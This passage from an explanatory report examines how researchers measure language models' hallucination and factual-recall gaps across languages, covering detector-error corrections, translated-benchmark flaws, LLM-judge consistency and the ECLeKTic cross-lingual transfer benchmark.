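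Inserted errors may also differ from the ones models make on their own. The annotators thought 47 percent of the inserted errors were unlikely to fool a reader. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, collected natural errors instead. They put questions in 14 languages to 24 models without showing them the Wikipedia passage that held the answer, and GPT-4o marked where each reply departed from the facts. On 100 English replies, GPT-4o's marks overlapped by 71 percent with the combined marks of three people, whose own marks overlapped by 77 percent on average. The researchers did not repeat this comparison in the other 13 languages.

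### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector flags some words that are true and misses some that are false. Its precision is the share of flagged words that really are false, and its recall is the share of all false words that it flags. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues use both to turn the flagged share into an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the errors that the detector missed. Suppose a detector flags 10 percent of the words in each of two languages:

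| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Words flagged, out of 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Flagged words that are false | 60 | 40 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| All false words | 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80 | 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 |
| True rate | 8% | 5% |

The raw figures are identical, but the true rate in language A is more than 50% higher than in language B. Comparing languages by raw detector output can therefore show a gap that does not exist or miss a real one.

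The correction can be wrong because a detector's precision depends on how common false words are. In language A, the detector catches 75 percent of false words and wrongly flags 40 of the 920 true ones, or about 4.3 percent. If a better model writes in the same language with only 20 false words per 1,000, the same detector flags 15 of them and about 43 of the 980 true words, so its precision drops from 60 to 26 percent. A correction that still uses 60 percent gives an estimate of 46 false words, more than twice the real number.

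Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 that avoids this problem. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models, and the same algebra works for a detector:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of true words that the detector does not flag, here about 95.7 percent. For the better model, the formula gives the correct rate, 0.0141 ÷ 0.7065, or 2 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the assumptions behind this approach can still hold when the answers under study differ from those used to test the grader. Precision measured on the test answers does not transfer to different answers in this way.

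However, no formula can make up for a poor detector. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If a detector catches only a third of the errors, the denominator is at most 0.33, and a one-point error in the flagged share becomes an error of at least three points in the estimate.

The weakness of the precision-based formula could bias the rates published in the 30-language study. GPT-4 inserted about 41,900 errors into the test answers, or nearly five per answer of three to five sentences. Real answers probably contain fewer errors. If so, the detector's precision is lower on them than in the test, and the published rates are too high. But if natural errors are harder to spot than inserted ones, the detector also misses a larger share of them than it did in the test, which would make the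 rates too low. The net effect is unknown and could differ between languages.

### Whether the rate follows the amount of text online

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues had GPT-4 write 51,133 questions about 25,685 Wikipedia articles, taken from each language's own edition. They put the questions to 11 open models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters and ran the detector on the answers. After correction, the models hallucinated between 7 and 12 percent of their tokens, averaged over the 30 languages.

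The researchers found no correlation between a language's hallucination rate per token and the amount of text it has online, measured by its share of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, or by its number of Wikipedia articles. Sindhi had the lowest rate, 5.8 percent, although its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, and Hebrew had the highest, 16.8 percent. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, and those answers contained more false tokens in total but not a higher proportion of them.

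Much of Hebrew's high rate comes from the correction. On the GPT-4 test set, the detector's recall was 33 percent in Hebrew, the lowest in any language, so the formula multiplies the Hebrew flags by about 2.5, compared with about 1.2 for Sindhi. Undoing the correction shows that the detector flagged roughly 6.7 percent of the Hebrew tokens and 4.9 percent of the Sindhi ones. If recall in Hebrew had matched the average of 76 percent, the Hebrew estimate would be about 7 percent. No human annotator labelled any Hebrew, so there is no way to tell whether the detector is that weak in Hebrew or GPT-4's Hebrew labels are poor.

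The researchers defend using GPT-4's labels by comparing the resulting estimates with those based on human labels, in the five languages that have both. The two sets of estimates correlate strongly, at 0.83. But both use the same flags and differ only in the correction factor, so they would correlate to some extent even if the GPT-4 factors were poor. Switching to the human labels lowers the German estimates by about a quarter and raises the Arabic ones by about a tenth, so two languages with equal estimates under GPT-4's labels could differ by almost 50 percent under the human ones. Errors that large could easily hide a moderate link between hallucination and the amount of text available in a language.

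The choice of questions and languages might also have hidden a gap between languages. Chataigner and colleagues asked about the same people in every language, whereas the 30-language study used different questions in each. It accepted only articles of at least 2,000 characters with a good editing record, so its Sindhi questions concern subjects that Sindhi editors have covered well. It also left out languages that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote too badly to produce test data, such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil, and a gap would probably be widest in those languages.

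For these reasons, the 30-language result is weak evidence that the gap doesn't exist. It does show that a low-resource language won't necessarily have a high hallucination rate on every kind of question. The biographies are better evidence of a gap when the subject matter is the same, at least in models of that generation.

In the study, smaller models hallucinated more overall, especially those that supported many languages. Models with more officially supported languages also had higher hallucination rates, with a correlation of 0.88 and a p-value of 0.049. Together, these values imply only five data points, so a single unusual model family could explain the correlation.

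Thoresen and Smart, by contrast, found a clear gap when models answered from a given passage. Their training data covers 215 languages rather than the 306 planned, because they ran short of resources. Their detectors cover 30 languages and their published results cover four. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one flagged token.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
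|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7 | 17 | 52 | 60 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2 | 4 | 12 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Cogito 32B | 1 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Cogito 70B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 19 |

These figures are not corrected for precision and recall. False alarms alone could explain the largest model's difference between 3 percent in English and 19 percent in Icelandic only if the detector flagged about one in six correct Icelandic answers, which is possible. Thoresen and Smart report their detectors' accuracy only for Danish and German, where it is about 90 percent per token. The drop from 60 to 18 percent within Icelandic is more reliable than the gap between languages, because the same detector was used for all five models.

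### Recognising a false statement is a different skill

Two other multilingual benchmarks billed as hallucination tests, and parts of a third, measure whether a model can recognise false statements that someone else has written. They don't measure how often the model produces false statements itself. A model may correctly reject the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia and still invent a birth date when it writes a biography.

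In *Poly-FEVER*, Zhang, Anjum and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, three sizes of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 8B to label claims as true or false. They translated English claims into ten other languages, which gave 77,973 labelled claims. GPT-3.5 was right on 66 percent of claims in English and 45 percent in Arabic. Guessing would give about 50 percent if true and false claims were equally common.

That gap depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. With a revised prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 64 percent in English and 61 percent in Arabic, so the gap shrank from 20 points to less than 4. The same revision lowered the Tamil score from 56 to 41 percent. Llama 2 70B scored only 19 percent in Tamil, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it probably failed to follow the instructions rather than merely lacking the facts. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rephrase the claims before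 judging them, to imitate a model checking its own text, but the content still came from the dataset.

The test in *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is even further from ordinary use, because the model being tested is told that there is an error and is given the correct text for comparison. GPT-4o inserted one error into a correct answer or summary in English, Arabic, Hindi or Turkish. The tested model then had to classify the error as a wrong name, a wrong relation or an unsupported addition.

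On question answering, GPT-4o scored highest, at 89 percent in English and 81 percent in Hindi. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that it may have had an advantage because it was classifying errors it had inserted itself. Mistral 7B, one of the weakest models in the test, scored 66 percent in English and 57 percent in Hindi. The drop from English to Hindi was about the same for both models.

Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues (2025), in *BHRAM-IL*, compiled 36,047 questions in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia and tested 14 open models on 10,265 of them. Most of the tasks require a short output, such as a name, a number or a list of events in order, so they measure errors that models produce, but not in long answers. The true-or-false questions and the ill-posed ones, such as "Who is the Prime Minister of Gujarat?" (Indian states have chief ministers), test whether models recognize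 errors. The models averaged 0.57 out of 1 on ill-posed questions in English and around 0.38 in the Indian languages.

Terdalkar and colleagues also count an answer in the wrong language as a hallucination, even if it is true, so a correct English answer to a Hindi question scores zero under their strict scoring. Between 16 and 47 percent of answers were in the wrong language, depending on the model and the prompt. When the researchers gave credit for correct answers in the wrong language and allowed small differences in spelling, the average score rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Treating the strict score as a measure of truthfulness would therefore greatly overstate how much these models make up.

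Recognition scores indicate how far a model can be trusted to check answers in a given language. Both claim-by-claim checking and GPT-4's error labels rely on that ability.

### Which models the figures describe

Nearly all of these studies tested open models, many of them small. The two that measured long answers across the most languages used models from 2024.

| Study | Models tested | Released |
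|---|---|---|
| *Multi-FAct* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Chataigner and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen2, Aya-23 (7 to 72 billion parameters) | 2024 |
| Obaid ul Islam and colleagues | Llama 3, Aya-23, EuroLLM, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B (about 2 to 9 billion) | 2024 |
| Thoresen and Smart | Qwen3, Gemma 3, Cogito (0.6 to 70 billion) | 2025 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 | 2023 to 2024 |
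| Abdaljalil and colleagues | 14 models, from PaLM 2 to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2023 to 2025 |
| Terdalkar and colleagues | 14 open models, including Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS | 2024 to 2025 |

Larger models generally had lower hallucination rates in both large studies of long answers, so the chatbots of late 2026 probably make up much less than 7 to 12 percent of their words. It is less clear whether the gap between languages has also narrowed, but the small losses of the strongest 2026 models in *NaijaFacts* suggest that it has, at least for short questions about Britain and the United States.

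## Whether translated questions and automatic judges distort the comparison

Most comparisons between languages use translated questions, and many use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. A bad translation, or a judge that grades inconsistently across languages, can make the tested model's performance appear to differ between languages when it doesn't, or hide a real difference.

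### Errors in translated questions

The clearest case of a gap between languages caused by the test itself is in school mathematics. MGSM is a set of 250 word problems that professional translators put into ten languages, and developers often report new models' scores on it. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, tested 11 models on it. GPT-5 solved 97.6 percent of the problems in English, 95 percent in Swahili and only 80 percent in French. Swahili has far less text online than French, so the French test was probably faulty.

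Peter and colleagues found that some translations had changed the problem. One German version turned "every second glass costs only 60% of the price" into "each additional glass", and another asked how many girls were in the scouts instead of how many were not. A model that correctly solves such a problem gets a number that doesn't match the answer key. They also found that the program that read the answers parsed numbers by English conventions. French writers can put a dot where English has a comma, and the program read "2.000" as 2.

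Fixing both faults closed almost all of the gap for GPT-5:

| Version of the test | English (%) | French (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6 | 80.0 | 17.6 |
| Better reading of numbers only | 97.6 | 90.0 | 7.6 |
| Corrected questions only | 99.6 | 88.0 | 11.6 |
| Both | 99.6 | 98.4 | 1.2 |

The effect was even larger for Gemma 3 27B in Bengali, where the model often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals. Its score rose from 45 to 86 percent once the program could read those numerals, and to 91 percent with the corrected questions.

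On the corrected test, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every language each scored within two points of its best result. Weaker models still had gaps between languages. GPT-OSS 20B solved nearly all the problems in English but 81 percent in Swahili, and Gemma 3 12B dropped from 97 to 85 percent.

The method of correction may have slightly inflated the models' scores. Peter and colleagues took questions that most strong models failed, had Gemini retranslate them, and repeated this or reworded the questions until the models could solve them. That removes bad translations, but it could also replace a sound translation that the models had failed to understand. The best models also now score so close to 100 percent on MGSM that it can hardly distinguish between them, and Peter and colleagues accept that a harder test might still show a gap.

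Similar errors occur in tests of knowledge. MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and Global MMLU is a version in 42 languages. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) reports that Google Translate produced most of Global MMLU, that people corrected about a fifth of the text, and that questions were translated separately from their answer options. It also describes errors in Ukrainian versions of MMLU. "Aquatic organism" was translated with a word that means watery, like soup, and the answer option "Only I", where "I" is a Roman numeral, became "only me".

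Other translation mistakes make a question easier. Winogrande tests whether a model can tell which of two things a sentence is about. In one item, people worry that wine will ruin the bed and the blanket, but one of the two is not ruined. An existing Ukrainian translation puts the verb in the neuter, which fits the word for bed but not the word for blanket, so a model can choose the right answer from the grammar alone.

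Many tests of single facts also use templates, which can make translated questions ungrammatical. A translator renders "X is the capital of Y" once, and a program inserts the names. In Polish, the country's name has to change from *Polska* to *Polski* in that sentence, but a simple template leaves it unchanged. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, compared such templates with translations of whole sentences in four Slavic languages. Models retrieved significantly more facts when given the whole sentences, and five languages from other families showed a similar pattern. When the question is grammatical, models can therefore produce some of the facts they seem to lack outside English.

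### What better translation recovers

Yukhymenko and colleagues built a translation program that keeps each question together with its answer options. A language model writes several translations of each question, then either merges them or ranks them and corrects the best one. Four small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, scored higher on the new translations than on most existing ones. The average gain ranged from 0.9 points on MMLU to 3.4 points on Winogrande.

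A higher score does not prove that a translation is better, since removing an unintended clue to the answer should lower the score. In Ukrainian, the strongest of the four models lost 3.9 points on the new translation of Winogrande, while the other three gained. The program also did not recover everything lost in translation. In Bulgarian, all four models scored higher on a professional translation of Winogrande than on the automatic one, and three of the four did so on MMLU.

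Machine translation does not always lower scores. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) compares human and machine translations of reading and mathematics questions, using two models and 43 languages. Neither model was less accurate on the machine translations. The errors in MGSM, by contrast, came from professional translators, so a "human-translated" label does not guarantee quality.

In these tests, better wording raised scores by a few points, which is too little to explain a gap of 15 or 20. Errors in the answer key or in the program that reads the answers can cause a gap that large, but they are easier to find because they produce odd results, such as French scoring below Swahili.

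### How kappa measures agreement

A judge should give the same verdict on the same answer in any language. Researchers often test this with kappa, a statistic that measures how far agreement exceeds chance.

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers in English and the same 100 in Hindi. It marks 80 percent as correct in each language, and its English and Hindi verdicts agree on 80 answers. If the verdicts in the two languages were unrelated, both would be "correct" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the answers and "incorrect" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so chance alone would produce 68 percent agreement.

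kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the judge had marked only half the answers as correct in each language, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and the same 80 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

When nearly all the verdicts are the same, kappa can be low even though the graders rarely disagree. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, asked three people to label 100 Danish questions by whether they required cultural or regional knowledge. All three agreed on 84, but 277 of the 300 labels were "yes", so kappa was only 0.25.

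### Whether judges are consistent across languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models judge the same questions and answers in different languages, covering 25 languages in all and five tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and summaries. They report an average of about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two sets of verdicts, and conclude that language models are not yet reliable judges of multilingual output. However, their published values average only 0.24 for verdicts of correct or incorrect and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

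Those figures make the judges look less consistent than they were. Fu and Liu used only reference answers, so the right verdict was always "correct", and an accurate judge's verdicts would often match across languages by chance. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7 percent of the reading comprehension answers and had a kappa of 0.14. Together, these numbers imply that its verdicts matched in about 96 percent of comparisons between two languages. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but its verdicts there matched in only about 79 percent of comparisons.

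The mathematics answers came from the uncorrected MGSM. If a German problem differs in meaning from the English one, a judge is right to reject the reference answer in German, but doing so lowers the judge's kappa.

The rate of false rejections is stronger evidence against the judges. GPT-4o rejected about a third of the correct summaries and 15 percent of the correct mathematics answers. Llama 3.3 rejected nearly half of the correct translations. If a judge wrongly rejects the same share of answers in every language, it adds noise to the comparison but doesn't favor any language. If it rejects an extra 10 percent of correct answers in Telugu, it creates a gap of about 10 points. Fu and Liu found that verdicts in European languages usually agreed best with those in English, and that agreement was poor for low-resource languages. On mathematics, one judge's kappa between Telugu and English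 was 0.002. These results make it likely that rejection rates differ between languages, but they don't measure the difference.

The study contained no wrong answers, so it can't show how often judges accept false ones, which matters more for hallucination. A judge that accepts too many false answers in low-resource languages would hide a gap between languages, as detector errors may have done in the 30-language study of long answers.

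Newer judges are also inconsistent across languages when they choose the better of two answers. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) showed four judges 419 pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Between 10.7 and 14.4 percent of preferences flipped when the language changed, and every judge was most accurate in English. Some of these flips may be noise, because a judge can give two different verdicts on the same English text.

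*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) pairs an English answer with one in another language. Most judges tended to prefer the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some judges almost always chose English and others almost never did. A study that uses judges' preferences to rank answers in different languages could therefore get opposite results depending on the judge.

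Researchers can find these problems by comparing a judge's ratings with people's, but many don't do so in the languages where it matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges. In 23, researchers compared the judge's ratings with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. Eight reported no check of the judge, and three of those used it to grade text in low-resource languages. Fifteen papers relied on a single family of models.

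Even when researchers check an automatic judge against human ratings, they may do so only in English. One team in the review built a judge to score dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. The review also describes earlier work in which GPT-4 gave higher scores than people did, mostly in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts, a bias that could hide poorer performance in those languages.

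### Whether the benchmarks measure language at all

Even with perfect translations and grading, a multilingual score may depend mostly on something other than language. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, tested three open models, each with and without extended reasoning, on two popular benchmarks, MT-AIME24 (translated competition mathematics problems) and INCLUDE (multiple-choice questions from local exams in 44 languages).

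The ranking of the six variants on MT-AIME24 had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their ranking on a similar English mathematics test. This is a strong match, but the sample is small. With six entries, 0.94 means that the rankings were identical except that two neighbours had swapped places. The correlation between INCLUDE and an English knowledge test was 0.83. Neither MT-AIME24 nor INCLUDE predicted which models users preferred on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers (−0.09 and −0.26).

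Skorobogat and colleagues also sorted one model's errors by hand in 11 languages. Most errors on MT-AIME24 were faulty reasoning, and most on INCLUDE were wrong facts. Few came from misreading the question. They conclude that these benchmarks measure reasoning and factual recall, not command of a language.

That is a good objection when developers cite such scores as proof that a model writes well in Thai. It matters less for hallucination, because a test of closed-book accuracy should measure factual recall. The correlations also compare models with one another, so they don't measure the gap between languages within a model.

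An alternative test, called Lost in Translation, has a model translate an English text through four languages in turn, for example Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and then back into English. An LLM judge compares the final text with the original and deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as invented content. A text passes if it keeps at least 80 of its 100 points. The judge reads only English, so it doesn't need to know the other four languages. The test measures faithfulness rather than factuality, since a model can fail it only by losing or changing what the original text said.

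The table gives the percentage of texts that passed, averaged over chains of languages. The low-resource chains also include some larger languages, such as Spanish and Arabic.

| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 95 | 59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 | 81 | 32 |
| GLM-5 (with reasoning) | 90 | 80 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81 | 58 | 1 |
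| Qwen3 235B | 68 | 47 | 0.2 |

If each of the five translation steps preserved 90 percent of the texts well enough, only 59 percent would survive all five, so Gemini's result is compatible with fairly good translation at each step. One very weak language in the chain could produce the same figure. The test's strongest support, a correlation of 0.94 with user votes, comes from a simpler version that translates English into one other language and back. That version used seven languages, all with plenty of available text, such as French and Japanese, so it is unknown how well the test predicts users' experience in Hausa.

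In *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested 14 open models on nine multilingual benchmarks and found that translation quality predicted the scores well. This seems at first to contradict the finding that multilingual benchmarks follow English ability. For Phi-4, their main example, the median correlation between benchmark scores and the best measures of translation quality was between 0.87 and 0.91. On a reading test in 115 languages, it was 0.94.

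Skorobogat and colleagues compared models, whereas Issaka and colleagues compared languages within a model. Suppose, for example, that model A scores 90 in English and 60 in Amharic, while model B scores 70 and 40. Model A leads by 20 points in both languages because it reasons better, so the models rank the same in Amharic as in English. Each model also loses 30 points in Amharic because it handles Amharic badly, so its own scores depend on how well it handles each language.

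Part of the correlation that Issaka and colleagues found may come from bad test questions. It reached 0.97 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test that they used in machine-translated form. If translation programs do badly in a language, the questions in that language will be worse, and the model probably translates badly into it too. Its test and translation scores would then both be low, even if it could have answered well-written questions. The median correlation was weakest, at 0.62, for INCLUDE, whose questions come from local exams. It was also fairly weak for MGSM (0.72), and some correlations on other benchmarks were calculated from only three languages.

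### Which findings survive better tests

Researchers can avoid many of these faults by writing questions in the target language, giving the judge a reference answer, or having people grade the answers, though each method has limits.

Questions originally written in the language being tested matter most for local facts. Thellmann and colleagues ranked 29 models on translated MMLU and on tests originally written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. On Swedish entrance and licensing exams, the translated and native tests put about 95 percent of model pairs in the same order. On a test of facts about Sweden, agreement fell to about 75 percent. That test was also the only one with open answers instead of multiple choice, which may explain some of the difference. A translated benchmark can therefore be a much better guide to a model's academic knowledge in Swedish than to its knowledge of Sweden.

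Questions written originally in each language can't measure a language gap on their own, because each language gets different questions. Skorobogat and colleagues point out that INCLUDE tests German with questions about driving licences and French with questions on other topics. A lower score in German might only mean that the German questions were harder.

A reference answer makes an automatic judge's task easier because the judge only has to compare two texts, and the judges in the BBC news study by Suzgun and colleagues agreed closely. When a different team of people grades each language, as in the EBU study, differences between the teams can also affect the comparison.

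The gap between English and Spanish in ISD's election study holds up fairly well against all of these objections, because people graded both languages against the same reference answers. The gaps that remain for weaker models on the corrected MGSM also hold up, as does the sharp drop in low-resource translation chains, where the judge saw only English. Chataigner and colleagues' gap in biographies is less certain, because it depends on checks by Mistral 7B.

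The evidence does not support a large gap between English and French in mathematics, at least for the best models. Differences of a few points between languages are also doubtful unless someone has checked both the translations and the judge in each language.

The evidence is scarcest for the languages where a gap is most likely. None of the 33 papers in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* covered an Indigenous American language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages covered were Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá.

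## The view that facts learned in one language do not reach another

Careful translation and grading remove some gaps between languages, but not all. One explanation for the rest is that a model can learn a fact from text in one language and then fail to produce it in another. Goldman and Shaham (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, give the example of the Sarwadharma inscription, an ancient artefact from eastern Java. A chatbot can supply its date, 1269, when a user asks in Indonesian, but gives less informed answers in Chinese or German. Goldman and Shaham argue that only the choice of language keeps the user from the fact.

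A model that can date the inscription only in Indonesian has learned the fact but can't give it to a user who asks in German. The wrong answers about Nigeria in *NaijaFacts*, by contrast, are likely due to facts the model never learned.

English speakers can also get less accurate answers. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, gave four models about 3,900 factual questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic multiple-choice tests, both in the original language and in English translation. The models did better in the original language in 10 of 12 comparisons. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, for example, got 78 percent of the Korean questions right in Korean and 68 percent in English. Google's translation program produced the English versions, so bad translations may explain part of the drop. When Kang and Kim told the models to think in the original language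 and answer in English, scores rose by 0.1 to 3.2 points, much less than most of the drops.

### Early tests of factual recall

Researchers tested factual recall in many languages before chatbots became common. In LAMA, a 2019 English test, models completed sentences about facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. X-FACTR (2020) and a multilingual version of LAMA (2021) extended the method to other languages. In 2023, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza compared how models ranked the possible answers in different languages.

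Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLEKTIC*, point out that tests of this kind have usually used translated English datasets, which contain many famous facts. A model can learn the capital of France separately from French, Hindi and Korean text, so a correct answer in all three languages doesn't show that the fact transferred from one to another. To measure cross-lingual transfer, a test needs facts that the model could have learned in only one language.

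### How ECLeKTic works

ECLeKTic is a set of closed-book questions about topics that have a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. Seven use the Latin alphabet (English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German and Indonesian), and the other five are Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Hindi and Hebrew. The article's language is the source language, and the others are target languages. One German question is about who usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters.

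Goldman and colleagues sampled 100 articles in each of 12 languages from a July 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Each article had at least 200 characters and 100 views in 2023, and none had an equivalent in the other 11 languages. Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators then discarded questions about general knowledge and added any context that a foreign reader would need. For instance, they changed "Survivor" in a Hebrew question to the Israeli adaptation of Survivor. This left 384 questions. A program translated each into the other 11 languages, adding 4,224 versions, and a second group of annotators checked and corrected the translations.

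The benchmark has two scores. Both count question-and-language pairs, such as one German question asked in Hindi:

overall success = pairs right in both source and target ÷ all pairs

transfer score = pairs right in both source and target ÷ pairs right in the source

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions in one source language and one target language:

| | Right in source | Also right in target | Overall success | Transfer score |
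|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 60 | 40 | 40% | 67% |
| Weak model | 10 | 9 | 9% | 90% |

The weak model has the better transfer score because it loses only one of the few facts it knows. Goldman and colleagues therefore treat overall success as the main score. But overall success also rises when a model simply learns more facts, so neither score is enough on its own.

### Results from 2025

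In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall success, 41.6 percent, with a transfer score of 65.0. GPT-4o had the best transfer score, 67.0. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had transfer scores between 17 and 40. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the transfer score rose quickly with size up to 14 billion parameters, but a model five times larger scored only about 7 points higher. By April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 52.6 percent overall success and a transfer score of 77.0.

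Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help:

| Help in the prompt | Overall success (%) | Transfer score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 62.3 |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3 | 64.4 |
| Name of the source language | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Title of the source article, in its own language | 47.4 | 75.8 |
| Text from the source article | 94.3 | 96.0 |

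The last row shows that the model could read a passage in one language and answer in another. Goldman and colleagues infer that the difficulty is in retrieving the fact. However, the article text also supplied facts the model may never have learned. The model's accuracy in the source language, calculated by dividing overall success by the transfer score, was only about 55 percent without help.

The title is better evidence because it usually doesn't contain the answer. It raised the transfer score by more than 13 points, so the model could evidently retrieve some facts it had failed to produce in the target language. But source-language accuracy also rose, to about 63 percent, so part of the benefit was unrelated to transfer between languages.

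### Newer models and a problem with the transfer score

In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) ran ECLeKTic on 20 models and asked every question ten times in each language. The table shows six of them. Its source figures are the published target accuracy plus the published gap.

| Model | Right in source (%) | Right in target (%) | Transfer score (%) | HAT score (%) |
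|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9 | 44.5 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 | 44.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28.1 | 22.6 | 55.3 | 68.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash got about 53 percent of pairs right in both languages (68.5 percent × 0.78), close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's result a year earlier. The two teams used different prompts and judges, so small differences between their results mean little.

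The transfer score can make transfer look worse than it is. Suppose a model gets each question right half the time in German and half the time in Hebrew. It is equally accurate in both languages, but if its answers are independent, only half of its correct German answers will also be correct in Hebrew, giving a transfer score of 50 percent. Like the Jaccard index, the transfer score therefore tends to rise with accuracy even when transfer does not improve.

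For Gemini 3 Flash, about 15 percent of all pairs were right in the source language and wrong in the target. But about 7 percent were wrong in the source and right in the target, which can't be a failure of transfer. Accuracy therefore fell by a net 8 points, much less than you would expect from a transfer score of 78.

Bajpai and colleagues propose the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score to correct for this. For each question, they record how often the model is right in the source language and, on average, in the target languages. They then fit a straight line through zero:

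expected success in target = HAT score × success in source

A model that does equally well in both has a HAT score of 100 percent. By this measure, Gemini 3 Flash is only slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although its transfer score is 12 points higher.

Bajpai and colleagues conclude that progress on ECLeKTic has stalled, but their data are mixed. When they divided the models strictly by training cutoff date, the median HAT score was 65 percent for the older group and 75 percent for the newer one. The difference disappeared when they counted some newer models in the older group to improve the fit of the lines. By contrast, the best models have nearly closed the gap between languages in school mathematics. Progress in reasoning across languages therefore doesn't guarantee similar progress in recalling facts.

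### Whether a missing Wikipedia article means a missing fact

All these scores depend on assumptions about training data that nobody outside the AI companies can inspect. Goldman and colleagues assume that the models saw each fact several times in its source language. They also assume that if a Wikipedia edition has no article on a topic, the web has little about it in that language.

The second assumption can easily fail. The name of Brad Pitt's German voice actor could appear in an English article about him, or in a film magazine. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) looked at a Hindi question about which part of a goddess's body fell at Pavagadh. They found the name Pavagadh on web pages in English and Korean as well as Hindi.

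If a model learned the fact directly in the target language, ECLeKTic would wrongly count a correct answer as transfer, and its scores would understate the barrier. But the Pavagadh example also suggests that facts can transfer, because Gemini answered correctly in almost every language, including those in which Piratla and colleagues found no mention of the name. Across the six languages they compared, the number of languages in which a name appeared on the web poorly predicted the number in which the model answered correctly.

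Goldman and colleagues made a second version of the test from popular articles, each missing from at least one of the 12 Wikipedias. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the first version, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 67.8. This makes it less likely that obscure topics explain the results. The second version also relies on the assumption about missing articles, so it does not test that assumption.

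*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) partly addresses the problem with a separate benchmark for facts that are available in the language of the question. But to be sure where a model learned a fact, researchers have to control its training.

### Removing Persian text from training

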